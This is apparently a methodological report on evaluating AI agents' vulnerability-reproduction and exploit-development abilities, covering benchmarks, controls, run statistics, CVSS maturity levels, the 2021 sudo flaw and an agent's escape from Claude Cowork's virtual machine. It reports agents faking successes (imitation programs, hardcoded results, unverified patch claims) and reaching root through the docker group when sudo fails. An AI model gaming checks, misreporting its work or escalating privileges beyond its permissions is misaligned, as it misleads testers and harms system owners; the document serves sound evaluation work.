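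The agent receives a short description of the bug and the source code from before the fix. It has to produce a proof of concept, in this case an input that triggers the bug. The testers build the old and patched versions of the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program and report an error when it misuses memory. The agent succeeds if its input crashes the old version but not the patched one, which serves as a negative control in every task.

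Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on the full benchmark, at 17.9%. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 scored 22.0% with high reasoning effort and 7.7% with minimal effort. Newer models do much better on related tests, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

The oracle's mistakes are more useful for planning a test. Across the experiments, 759 of the agents' inputs also crashed the patched version, which served as the control, and the oracle counted them as failures. This was usually right, since the agent had triggered some other bug. But the researchers also found 18 patches that hadn't completely fixed the original bug. An agent that reproduced the right bug would then have been counted as a failure because the control was still vulnerable. The researchers replaced those controls with later, fully fixed versions.

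When the researchers tried the 759 inputs on the latest versions of the programs, 35 still caused crashes. The researchers traced these to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. A tester who sees an unexpected result on a control should therefore investigate it before discarding the run.

CyberGym's method doesn't suit the docker route, because nothing crashes when a container changes a file. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on sanitizers excludes flaws in a program's logic.

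### CVE-Genie: rebuilding the vulnerable system

CVE-Genie covers more kinds of flaw. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, describe it as a chain of agents that starts from a CVE entry and works through four stages:

- It collects the source code, any security advisory and the patch.
- It installs the vulnerable version and gets it running.
- It writes an exploit and tries it.
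- It writes a verifier, a program that prepares the system, runs the exploit unchanged and checks the result.

Other models review the installation, the exploit and the verifier. One of the vulnerabilities, which no sanitizer would have detected, let anyone delete data from a web application without logging in. The verifier for this vulnerability added a record to the application's database, ran the exploit and checked whether the record had disappeared.

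CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities (51%) published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77. It made up to three attempts at each, so its success rate in a single attempt would be lower.

The critics were there to catch the agents' shortcuts. When an installation failed, an agent sometimes built a simplified imitation of the program and attacked that instead. Agents also installed the newest release of a package when they needed an old, vulnerable one. One early verifier only searched the exploit's output for the name of an error, which the exploit could have printed without triggering it. After a critic objected, the agent added checks on the version and on where in the program the error arose.

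In an experiment with 15 vulnerabilities that CVE-Genie could normally reproduce, removing the critics cut successes to eight and increased false reproductions by 47%. But the critics also rejected some valid work, and an agent that had built an imitation usually didn't replace it with the real program even after five rounds of criticism.

CVE-Genie's final signal is weaker evidence than a random secret. Its verifier prints a fixed string when its conditions hold, so the string is only as reliable as those conditions. The procedure Ullah and colleagues describe also doesn't include running the exploit on the patched version. The reliability of the result therefore depends heavily on critics that are themselves language models.

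### Their successors in 2026

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) withholds the bug description in its hardest setting, so the agent has to find a vulnerability, trigger it and write a patch. The oracle checks the agent's work in four stages. The agent's input must crash the original program, its patch must stop that crash, and the project's own tests must still pass. The last stage checks whether the patch also stops the crash that OSS-Fuzz originally found.

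On 920 vulnerabilities, GPT-5.4 passed the first three stages in 65.9% of tasks and all four in 22.2%, largely because it often found and fixed a bug other than the intended one. The 65.9% figure is the right evidence for a claim that an agent can find and fix bugs, but a claim about a particular bug should rest on the 22.2%. Patches counted in either figure may still be poor, because some only added a check where the crash appeared and left the underlying defect in place.

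ExploitGym tests the step that follows CyberGym's. The agent gets an input that triggers a bug and must turn it into an exploit that runs code with rights it shouldn't have. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, Google's V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. To succeed, the agent must obtain a newly generated secret. A second agent then reads the log to judge whether the first used the intended bug.

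Claude Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks, but only 157 of these counted as successes. GPT-5.5 obtained it in 210 tasks, of which 120 counted. In most of the cases that didn't count, the agent had found a nearby bug that was easier to exploit.

The researchers tested two of the judges on 58 runs that human experts had labelled. Codex with GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, while Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted two exploits that used an unrelated bug. Only Claude Code judged Mythos Preview's runs, so Mythos Preview's score of 157 may be slightly too high.

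### What happens without a control

Chen's audit also examined 102 cases from a benchmark in which language models had tried to reproduce known vulnerabilities. Each case came with a script, and many scripts contained their own oracle. Among the cases that seemed to show a vulnerability, Chen managed to test 30 on a patched version, and 20 of those gave the same signal. Chen also selected 19 cases to test with harmless input, and seven still signalled a vulnerability.

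One script appeared to reproduce a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, because the program crashed as expected. But the patched version crashed too. The script had passed an empty value to an OpenSSL function that needed a real one, which can crash any version. In another case, the attack succeeded, but the oracle recorded a failure because it was waiting for a file that never appeared.

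Chen estimates that these built-in oracles correctly identified 60% of real successes (their sensitivity) and 45% of real failures (their specificity). If a tester used such an oracle on 200 attempts, half of which had worked, it would report success for 60 of the 100 that worked and 55 of the 100 that didn't. Only 52% of its 115 reported successes would be genuine, barely above the 50% of all attempts that worked.

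These figures come from a single benchmark, and Chen calls them exploratory. They may also understate the tests' reliability. For some older systems, Chen tried to build the patched version from package archives that no longer received updates and didn't contain the fix. Those "patched" machines were still vulnerable, so a signal on one of them doesn't discredit the original test.

A control therefore needs checking too. For a flaw in sudo, the tester should confirm that the control's package contains the fix, which the short version number may not show. For the docker route, removing the user from the group isn't enough if the agent starts from a session that was already open, because its processes inherit the old memberships. The tester should start a new session and list its groups to confirm the change. If the control uses rootless Docker, the tester should also check that the system-wide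 daemon is off.

To test the agent's behaviour, the tester can add a control like Lim and Neo's project rule, leaving the docker group as it is and telling the agent not to change system files.

### How many runs are enough?

One successful run shows that an agent can reach root, but it gives very little information about how often the agent will. If that was the only run, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 2.5% to 100%. The lower limit is 2.5% because the interval excludes rates that would give a result this good less than 2.5% of the time, and with a single run, the chance of success is the rate itself.

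Larger samples help more slowly than one might expect. GPT-4-Turbo's best result in the experiments by Happe and colleagues was ten machines out of twelve, or 83%. A common way to calculate an interval for a small sample is Wilson's formula, in which *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

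With *p* = 10/12 and *n* = 12, this gives 0.75 ± 0.20, or about 55 to 95%. The formula also treats the twelve machines as a random sample, but the researchers chose them to cover different weaknesses, so the uncertainty about other machines is greater than the interval suggests.

A run of failures is also easy to overinterpret. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* in each run, it fails 30 times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^30, which equals 5% when *p* is 9.5%. An agent that takes the docker route in nearly one session in ten therefore has a one in twenty chance of never taking it in 30 test runs. Lowering this upper limit on *p* to 1% would take about 300 runs with no success.

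Rare behaviour is easy to miss. If an agent finds a way around sudo in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 independent runs is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 runs.

This is why showing that a model can do it once doesn't show that it does it dependably. A model that succeeds in half its runs has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten. One success may be enough for an attacker, but a company that wants an agent to check its own servers for weaknesses needs the agent to succeed nearly every time, or the company will wrongly conclude that some servers are safe.

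In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 tasks with one two-hour attempt at each. When the researchers pooled the successes of all the models, including some six-hour runs, the total was 239. The pooled total is a better guide to what somebody with several models and plenty of time could achieve, but no single model came close to it in the two-hour runs.

A few runs can be enough to compare two models if the difference is large. On the benchmark's docker machine, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in ten of ten runs (Wilson interval 72 to 100%) and the trained Qwen model in two of ten (6 to 51%). The intervals don't overlap, so Claude is very likely better on this machine, even though neither success rate is known precisely.

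This arithmetic assumes the runs are independent. They aren't if the agent remembers earlier sessions or if files from one run remain for the next. The tester should restore the whole machine before each run and turn off any memory feature. Ten runs on each of 12 machines also aren't equivalent to one run on each of 120, because a model may fail repeatedly on the same machine for the same reason, as the trained Qwen model did.

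### What else can defeat a test

If a model has seen the solution in its training data, a high score may partly reflect memory. Wang and colleagues checked for this in CyberGym by comparing each model's scores on vulnerabilities that became public before and after its knowledge cutoff, and found no statistically significant difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on the older ones and 12.5% on the newer ones.

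The check can't rule out a moderate effect, though. GPT-4.1 scored 9.7% on the older vulnerabilities and 5.6% on the newer ones, but with only 142 newer tasks, that gap could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). Shi and colleagues got a similar result for GPT-5.2, which scored 21.7% before its cutoff and 13.0% after it. That difference wasn't statistically significant either.

When testing whether an agent will use the docker group when sudo fails, it doesn't matter where the agent learned about it. But to test whether a model can devise a route itself, the tester needs one that nobody had described before the model's training cutoff, so that the model can't simply recall it. This rules out the docker group, which was already documented.

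The company that runs a hosted model can change or withdraw it. By the time Shi and colleagues tested for memorisation, Gemini 3 Pro was already deprecated, so they left it out. A tester can save the files of an open-weight model and run the same model later. With a hosted model, it helps to record the full model identifier and the date of every run, and to alternate runs between the vulnerable machine and the control, so that if the company changes the model partway through, the change affects both.

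The type of account also matters, because two people could truthfully report opposite results for what appears to be the same model. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 120 tasks under a programme that gives approved researchers access without OpenAI's usual safety filters. With the filters on and the standard prompt, it didn't succeed in any, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools.

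Information in the prompt can also change the result. In CyberGym, GPT-4.1 reproduced the intended bug in 3.5% of tasks when it had only the source code, and in about 9% when it also had a description of the bug. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions that the other models didn't, so its lead may not be entirely due to the model. For the docker claim, even a passing mention of containers could be a hint. An instruction to finish the job by any means would be worse, because the agent could reasonably take it as permission.

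Finally, a model can get a passing score without doing the task. *PoC-Gym* (2026), which tested exploits for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java programs, found that models often produced code that seemed to work when run. Some of this code simulated the vulnerability or had the expected result written into it. Tracing which parts of the real program had run exposed many of these false successes.

The tester can reduce the opportunities for this. Shi and colleagues prevented agents from editing the tests and build files. In the logs of failed runs, they found that some agents claimed to have written a working patch without checking. *AnyPoC* (2026) describes a separate checker that runs each proof of concept again in a fresh environment. The checker can't see the first agent's reasoning, so it can't be persuaded by it, but it is also a language model and can make mistakes.

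### Sharing evidence without publishing an attack

Readers can use a full log of a successful attack to repeat it. This hardly matters for the docker route, since Docker's own documentation explains the danger. The log may still contain passwords, access tokens or private file names, and the tester should remove these and mark where they were.

An unpatched vulnerability calls for more caution. The CyberGym researchers reported the new vulnerabilities they found to the projects' maintainers and said they would withhold the triggering inputs until a patch was available or 90 days had passed. The vulnerabilities in the benchmark itself had all been patched for at least three months.

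Ullah and colleagues published CVE-Genie's exploits, verifiers and logs, so other researchers can replay the results, which they couldn't do from a success rate alone. The release covers only vulnerabilities with a public patch, which Ullah and colleagues argue prevents attackers from using the material against real systems. That is too optimistic, because many people install patches late, and a working exploit is most useful against them.

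When the full log would be dangerous to publish, a tester can send it privately to the maintainers and publish the claim, the versions, the permission settings, the number of runs and the results of the controls. The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the log, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. When the log is released later, readers can use the hash to check that it is the same file, but not that the log was genuine.

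An independent tester could prepare their own machine with their own secret, let the agent try to reach the secret, and publish only whether it succeeded there and on the control. Readers would have to trust the tester, but they wouldn't need to see the attack.

Material that is safe to publish should go in a permanent archive. Chen found publicly reachable material for only 59 of 104 papers. Links for two other papers worked when Chen first checked them but had expired by the time Chen tried to download the files.

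## What separates a proof of concept from a usable exploit?

A proof of concept shows that someone can trigger a vulnerability under stated conditions. A usable exploit reliably achieves its goal on the real systems it targets, and building one can take much more work than finding the bug. People may say "the exploit works" when they have only made a program crash, or when they can become root on almost any laptop with the same software. Even a test with a good oracle and a sound control can therefore leave it unclear how much an attacker gains.

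### Five stages

Most of the research concerns bugs in how programs handle memory. For these, the work falls roughly into five stages:

1. *Reaching the bug.* The attacker finds an input that makes the program run the faulty code. This may require particular settings or rights.
2. *Causing a crash.* The faulty code damages the program's memory and the program stops. Crashing a server over and over can do real harm, but it gives the attacker no new rights.
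3. *Controlling the effect.* The attacker chooses what the bug reads or overwrites, instead of causing random damage.
4. *Gaining root on one prepared machine.* The attacker uses that control to run their own code as root. A browser doesn't run as root, so there the equivalent is running the attacker's code inside the browser. The tester knows the exact software versions and may have switched off some defences.
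5. *Doing so dependably on real machines.* The exploit has to cope with different versions, other programs running at the same time and all the usual defences.

The defences exist because developers expect some bugs to remain. Operating systems place programs at random memory addresses so that an attacker doesn't know which addresses to target. Compilers can insert secret values that reveal when something has overwritten the memory next to them. Sandboxes limit what a program can do after an attacker takes it over, so the attacker may need a second bug to get out.

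The term "proof of concept" can refer to any of the first four stages. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the first two, where it shows that a bug is "reproducible or reachable" but not necessarily that an attacker could do harm with it.

### What the official maturity levels measure

The ten-point severity scores that the NVD and others publish come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which an association of security teams called FIRST maintains. The system includes an optional rating of how far exploitation has progressed. Version 3.1 calls this Exploit Code Maturity, and version 4.0 shortens the name to Exploit Maturity. Both versions have a "Not Defined" value, along with these levels:

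| Version | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Unproven | No exploit code is available, or an exploit is only theoretical |
| 3.1 | Proof-of-Concept | Code exists, but it doesn't work in all situations and a skilled attacker may have to change it a lot |
| 3.1 | Functional | Code works in most situations where the vulnerability exists |
| 3.1 | High | Code works in every situation or spreads by itself, or an attack needs no exploit code and the details are widely known |
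| 4.0 | Unreported | Nobody has reported an attack, and there is no public exploit code |
| 4.0 | Proof-of-Concept | Exploit code is public, but nobody has reported an attack |
| 4.0 | Attacked | Somebody has reported an attack, or there are tools that make attacks easier |

The older version comes closer to separating a proof of concept from a usable exploit because it is based on how widely the code works. The newer one is based mainly on what is publicly known and whether attackers have taken an interest. This probably makes it more helpful to a company deciding what to patch first, but even an unsuccessful attack can put a vulnerability in the top level.

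According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the rating lowers a vulnerability's score if someone confirms that there have been no attacks and that no exploit code or instructions are public. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, says that the organisation using the affected software is responsible for this assessment. If it doesn't make one, version 4.0 scores the vulnerability as though attackers were already using it, according to Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the documentation of a software library that calculates the scores. A published score may therefore be high only because nobody has checked for attacks or public exploit code.

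Neither version records how often an exploit succeeds, which distributions its author tried or which defences were enabled. Both also depend on what people have disclosed, so they can miss a reliable exploit that its owner keeps secret.

### The sudo flaw of 2021

On 26 January 2021, the security company Qualys announced CVE-2021-3156, a flaw in sudo that it nicknamed Baron Samedit. The case shows the stages clearly because Qualys described its failures as well as its successes, and no AI was involved. According to Qualys' *Baron Samedit* (2021), the bug had been in sudo since July 2011. It affected the default configuration, and any local user could exploit it without a password or an entry in sudo's rules.

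Sudo's *Buffer overflow in command line unescaping* explains the cause. When sudo prepares a command for a shell, one part of its code puts a backslash before each special character, and another part later removes the backslashes. An unusual combination of options made sudo skip adding the backslashes but still run the code that removes them. That code could then read past the end of the user's text and copy more data into a block of memory than it could hold.

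One short command was enough to reach the bug and cause a crash. CERT-EU's *Sudo Heap-based Buffer Overflow* even recommended using a crash to test whether a system was vulnerable. On Arch Linux the error message reported corrupted memory, while on Ubuntu it reported an invalid memory access.

The attacker also had unusually good control, and could choose the size of the block, the length of the overflow and almost everything in it. Even so, the researchers' first plan failed. They wanted sudo to load a false translation of one of its own messages, and wrote a program that tried random combinations of inputs until one overwrote the right piece of memory. The program found one, but sudo was using a language setting that turned translation off, so controlling that memory gave them no way to become root.

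The same program had also produced dozens of different crashes. By studying these and some odd files that sudo left behind, the researchers developed three exploits that did reach root:

- The first had to guess part of a randomised address. Qualys estimates a good chance of success after 4,096 tries, which works out at about 63% if each try has a 1 in 4,096 chance. The researchers also relied on crash details that Ubuntu lets ordinary users read. They report success on Ubuntu 20.04.
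- The second got sudo to load the attacker's code by a method that didn't require guessing an address. It worked on Ubuntu 20.04, Debian 10 and Fedora 33.
- The third depended on precise timing and on another, minor bug in sudo. They report success with it on Ubuntu 20.04 only. Sudo's developers had fixed the minor bug in January 2020, though not in the older series of releases, so this exploit presumably wouldn't have worked on Fedora 33, which had sudo 1.9.2.

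All three distributions had the flaw, and at least one exploit worked on each. But an attacker who had only the third exploit might have concluded that Fedora was safe. Qualys doesn't say how many times it ran each exploit, so its results show that gaining root access was possible but don't give a success rate. A week later, Qualys added that macOS, AIX and Solaris were reportedly vulnerable too, but it hadn't verified this.

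In *CVE-2021-3156* (2021), Qualys said it would not publish the exploit code it had used to get root on three distributions. Outsiders had only a detailed description and a command that crashed sudo. Someone rating the flaw that day from public code alone could hardly have gone above "Proof-of-Concept" in CVSS 3.1.

The two announcements also differ on which versions had the bug. Qualys says versions before 1.8.2 were safe, but the sudo project also lists 1.7.7 to 1.7.10p9 as affected. The project's list is the safer one to follow for a very old machine.

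### Why kernel exploits are unreliable

The first sudo exploit could fail thousands of times without stopping the attacker, because each failure crashed only that run of sudo. A failed kernel exploit can crash the whole machine and alert the administrator, so reliability matters more for kernel exploits and is also harder to achieve.

Many kernel exploits work only if two pieces of data are next to each other in memory, or if the attacker's data fills a gap the kernel has just freed. But other programs use the same pool of kernel memory and may fill the gap first. The kernel may also move the attacker's process partway through to another processor, which has its own list of free memory. Both problems are more common on a busy system, so an exploit that works nearly every time on an idle test machine may often fail on a busy server.

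In *Playing for K(H)eaps*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how well specialists make kernel exploits dependable. They interviewed 11 people, who had written an average of 24 complete kernel exploits each, about five common techniques for doing this. They then wrote exploits for 17 real vulnerabilities and measured how often each succeeded with and without the techniques.

Seven of the 11 specialists wrongly believed that one popular technique, which makes the kernel set aside fresh memory before the attack, helps with all three main types of memory bug. In the experiments, it helped only when a program wrote past the end of a block. When the bug involved memory the kernel had already released, the technique could make the exploit less reliable.

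Zeng and colleagues also developed a technique that improved reliability by 14.87% on average. Combining it with existing techniques raised the average improvement to 135.53%, and the combination did 67.86% better than exploits that human experts had stabilised. These figures are relative, so an exploit that worked 30% of the time would work about 71% of the time after a 135.53% improvement. One that already worked more than about 42% of the time couldn't improve that much, so much of the average must come from exploits that were unreliable to begin with.

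This matters when judging claims about an AI model, because a kernel exploit it writes may fail once through bad luck with memory and might succeed on the next attempt. Zeng and colleagues point out that overworked developers may postpone fixing a bug that seems too unreliable to exploit. Their results suggest this is risky, since someone with better techniques may more than double the success rate without learning anything new about the bug.

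### Firefox: from two successes to 181

In early 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in Firefox. According to Anthropic, the model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the first bug, one of them in a separate virtual machine. Mozilla then asked for the rest in bulk and assessed the 112 reports itself, so the evidence for these bugs doesn't come only from Anthropic.

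Exploiting the bugs was much harder. Anthropic gave them to the model and asked for attacks that could read and write a file on the target system. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits, a success rate below 1%. Both worked only in a test environment without some of Firefox's defences, most importantly the sandbox. The model therefore reached the fourth stage twice, but Anthropic says the sandbox would have contained these particular attacks. Anthropic judged success by its own file test and mentions no outside check of the exploits in its account.

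The company then repeated the experiment with a stronger model, making five attempts on each of 50 groups of crashes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 181 of the 250 attempts, about 72%, produced working exploits. In another 29, the model controlled the registers, the small stores that hold the values the processor is working on, but didn't complete an exploit. The earlier attempts were less standardised, so the comparison is inexact, but a difference in procedure is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

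Mythos Preview had only 50 groups of crashes to work from, so the 181 successes don't represent 181 different weaknesses. The sandbox was again absent. These results are much better evidence that the model could repeatedly reach the fourth stage than that it could take over an ordinary user's Firefox.

### What else Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview

Anthropic also runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can produce on a five-point scale, from a basic crash to full control over which instructions the program executes next. With one run on each of about 7,000 entry points, Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the lowest two grades and a handful in the next two. It reached the top grade on ten fully patched programs, or about one full takeover for every 60 minor crashes. Opus 4.6 produced at least about 250 crashes in the lowest two grades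 and one in the third.

Some bugs never got that far. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that lets an attacker write a few bytes outside the proper block of memory. Carlini and colleagues think it would be difficult to exploit. The model also found a way to damage a host's memory from inside a guest in a program that runs virtual machines, but it couldn't produce a working exploit. A bug in the OpenBSD operating system lets a remote attacker crash machines, which is serious even though the attacker never gains control of them.

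Other results went further. In one, Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities into a browser exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Anthropic also says that the model combined several Linux kernel flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine, and that developers have since patched them. This result is the closest to getting around sudo, because the attacker starts with an ordinary account and ends with root privileges.

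Outsiders could check little of this when Anthropic published it in April 2026. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so the company withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes of its evidence. Outside contractors reviewed 198 of the bug reports and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model had. That supports the claim that the bugs were real and serious, but it isn't evidence of how often the exploits worked.

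### Tests that outsiders helped to check

Two academic benchmarks provide better evidence on exploits. ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It divides exploit development into 16 capabilities that a program can check without a human or a language model. For the more advanced capabilities, the program replays the exploit with several random arrangements of memory, so an exploit that relies on an address from an earlier run should fail.

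According to Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, every model tested could trigger the bugs. Mythos Preview also ran arbitrary code in the V8 process for 21 of the 41 bugs. Only one other model did this, for two bugs, and it ran in a proprietary harness. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself but gave all the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them.

Mythos Preview exploited each of the 21 bugs at least once in two sets of three attempts, so the count doesn't show its chance of success in one attempt. V8's own sandbox was on, but an attacker who took over the V8 process would control something like one browser tab and would still have to get out of the browser to reach the rest of the computer.

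Public exploits for a 2023 bug in V8 worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had discussed the approach it used with someone who had written a public exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complicated. Cheng and colleagues note that real attackers may get only one try, so making an exploit more reliable can matter as much as getting it to work at all.

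The second benchmark is ExploitGym. For the main results on its 898 tasks, Wang and colleagues had switched off the defences they were studying, such as random memory addresses and V8's sandbox. They then switched the defences on and gave each model the tasks it had already solved:

| Model | Solved with defences off | Ordinary programs, defences on | V8, defences on | Linux kernel, defences on | Total, defences on |
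|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 25 | 17 | 3 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three other models each solved between 4 and 12 tasks with the defences off and none with them on. Mythos Preview was well ahead overall, but GPT-5.5 solved more of the kernel tasks, in which an agent has to gain rights that the kernel denied it. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of these without defences and 8 with them, compared with 12 and 3 for Mythos Preview.

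The defences clearly helped, but their effect may be smaller than the fall from 157 to 45 in the table. Each model had one attempt at a task in each setting, and a model that solved a task by luck might have failed a second attempt even without the defences. Wang and colleagues didn't report repeating the attempts without defences, which would have shown how much of the fall was due to chance.

With the defences off, GPT-5.4 turned a V8 bug into a working exploit. The original input crashed only a version of V8 that developers use for testing, while the ordinary version just reported a harmless error. The model found a way to read memory it shouldn't have been able to read, then used this to take control of the program and run another one with higher privileges. With the defences back on, the model could no longer run its code.

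An ExploitGym success also doesn't show that the exploit is reliable. An agent can try many times and restore its target to a clean state after a failure, so an exploit that usually fails can still pass if it works once within the two-hour limit. In a real attack on someone else's server, a crash might end the attempt.

A failure doesn't always show that the model lacks skill, because Wang and colleagues don't have a known exploit for every task and some of the bugs may be impossible to exploit. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they classified a bug as unexploitable, and that may sometimes have been correct. More time helped some models. Mythos Preview was still adding new successes after two hours, while Opus 4.6 had almost all of its successes in the first half hour.

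Anthropic ran the tests of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in ExploitGym, but success required a secret that the model couldn't make up. The results place the best models of spring 2026 firmly at the fourth stage, and they had some success against the defences that matter at the fifth. Newer models can probably do more.

### Claude Cowork: a flaw that needed the right surroundings

Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, works on files in folders the user selects. When it runs locally on a Mac, it works inside a Linux virtual machine. According to a July 2026 report in The Hacker News, researchers at Accomplish AI tested the version people were using, with its built-in protections in place. They connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message, and the agent broke out of the virtual machine and read and wrote files across the Mac without asking for permission.

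It used CVE-2026-46331, a flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that edits network packets. The attack depended on several conditions:

- The virtual machine's kernel had the flaw and would load the vulnerable module when a program needed it.
- An ordinary user in the virtual machine could create user and network namespaces. This gave the user administrator rights over a private network, which the vulnerable code requires.
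- The filter on what the session could ask of the kernel let these requests through.
- Cowork had made the Mac's entire file system available to root inside the virtual machine, with permission to write.

The first three conditions let the agent become root in the virtual machine. The fourth let it reach the Mac, where it had the logged-in user's rights but not root's. The kernel flaw would have been much less useful if Cowork had shared only the selected folder.

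This was a complete attack on a real product, so it went further than Opus 4.6's Firefox exploits. But the article describes one session and gives no success rate. It also doesn't include the message sent to the agent or say whether the agent wrote the exploit itself, so the case isn't evidence that Cowork would do this unasked or that its model can develop such an exploit. Accomplish AI shared the details with The Hacker News before publication, but the article mentions no independent test. The estimate that about 500,000 users were affected also comes from the company, which benefits from the attention.

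Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and didn't issue a fix. Programmes that receive such reports generally use that label for useful information that doesn't call for a specific repair. The article doesn't give a reason. Anthropic may have thought that the kernel's developers should fix the flaw, or that running Cowork in the cloud by default was enough, but both are guesses.

The article also refers to users affected before the flaw was "patched", which seems to contradict its statement that there was no fix. "Patched" probably means that the change to cloud sessions removed the problem for most users. People who still choose to run Cowork locally remain exposed, according to The Hacker News.

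Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI argues that patching this one kernel bug wouldn't be enough because similar ones appear regularly. He has a good case, since Anthropic can't prevent every kernel bug but does decide how much of the Mac the virtual machine can reach. Sharing only the selected folders would also limit the damage from the next bug.

His company also recommends preventing ordinary users from creating user namespaces, which closes one route to root. That would be reasonable inside Cowork's virtual machine, but on a developer's laptop it would normally stop rootless Docker from working. The developer could then go back to the standard Docker installation, which is riskier.

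### When there is nothing to develop

An agent that exploits a misconfiguration can skip most of this work. If Maria belongs to the docker group and the daemon runs as root, the agent can send the daemon a request it is designed to carry out, without crashing anything. Random memory addresses offer no protection because the request doesn't damage any memory, and a busy machine makes little difference.

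Researchers measuring exploit development therefore have to keep such routes out of their tests. Wang and colleagues excluded programs whose ordinary scripting features could already run commands or open files, because an agent could have succeeded with a line of script. They also removed such functions from their version of V8. The "High" level in CVSS 3.1 covers attacks that need no exploit code, but a mistake in one company's settings usually has no CVE and so gets no score.

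Some vulnerabilities are nearly as simple. Only users with a suitable rule could exploit the sudo host flaw of 2025, but they needed nothing more than an ordinary option.

An agent still has to recognise the opportunity and exploit it correctly. The trained Qwen model rarely managed this on the benchmark's docker machine, but stronger models did.

An unoriginal suggestion can therefore still work immediately. Commenters on the Codex report were right that the docker trick was old, but its age is no guide to the risk to a particular computer. If Maria's laptop has every update, a published kernel exploit will probably fail, but the docker trick will probably work, because updates fix bugs and don't change group memberships.
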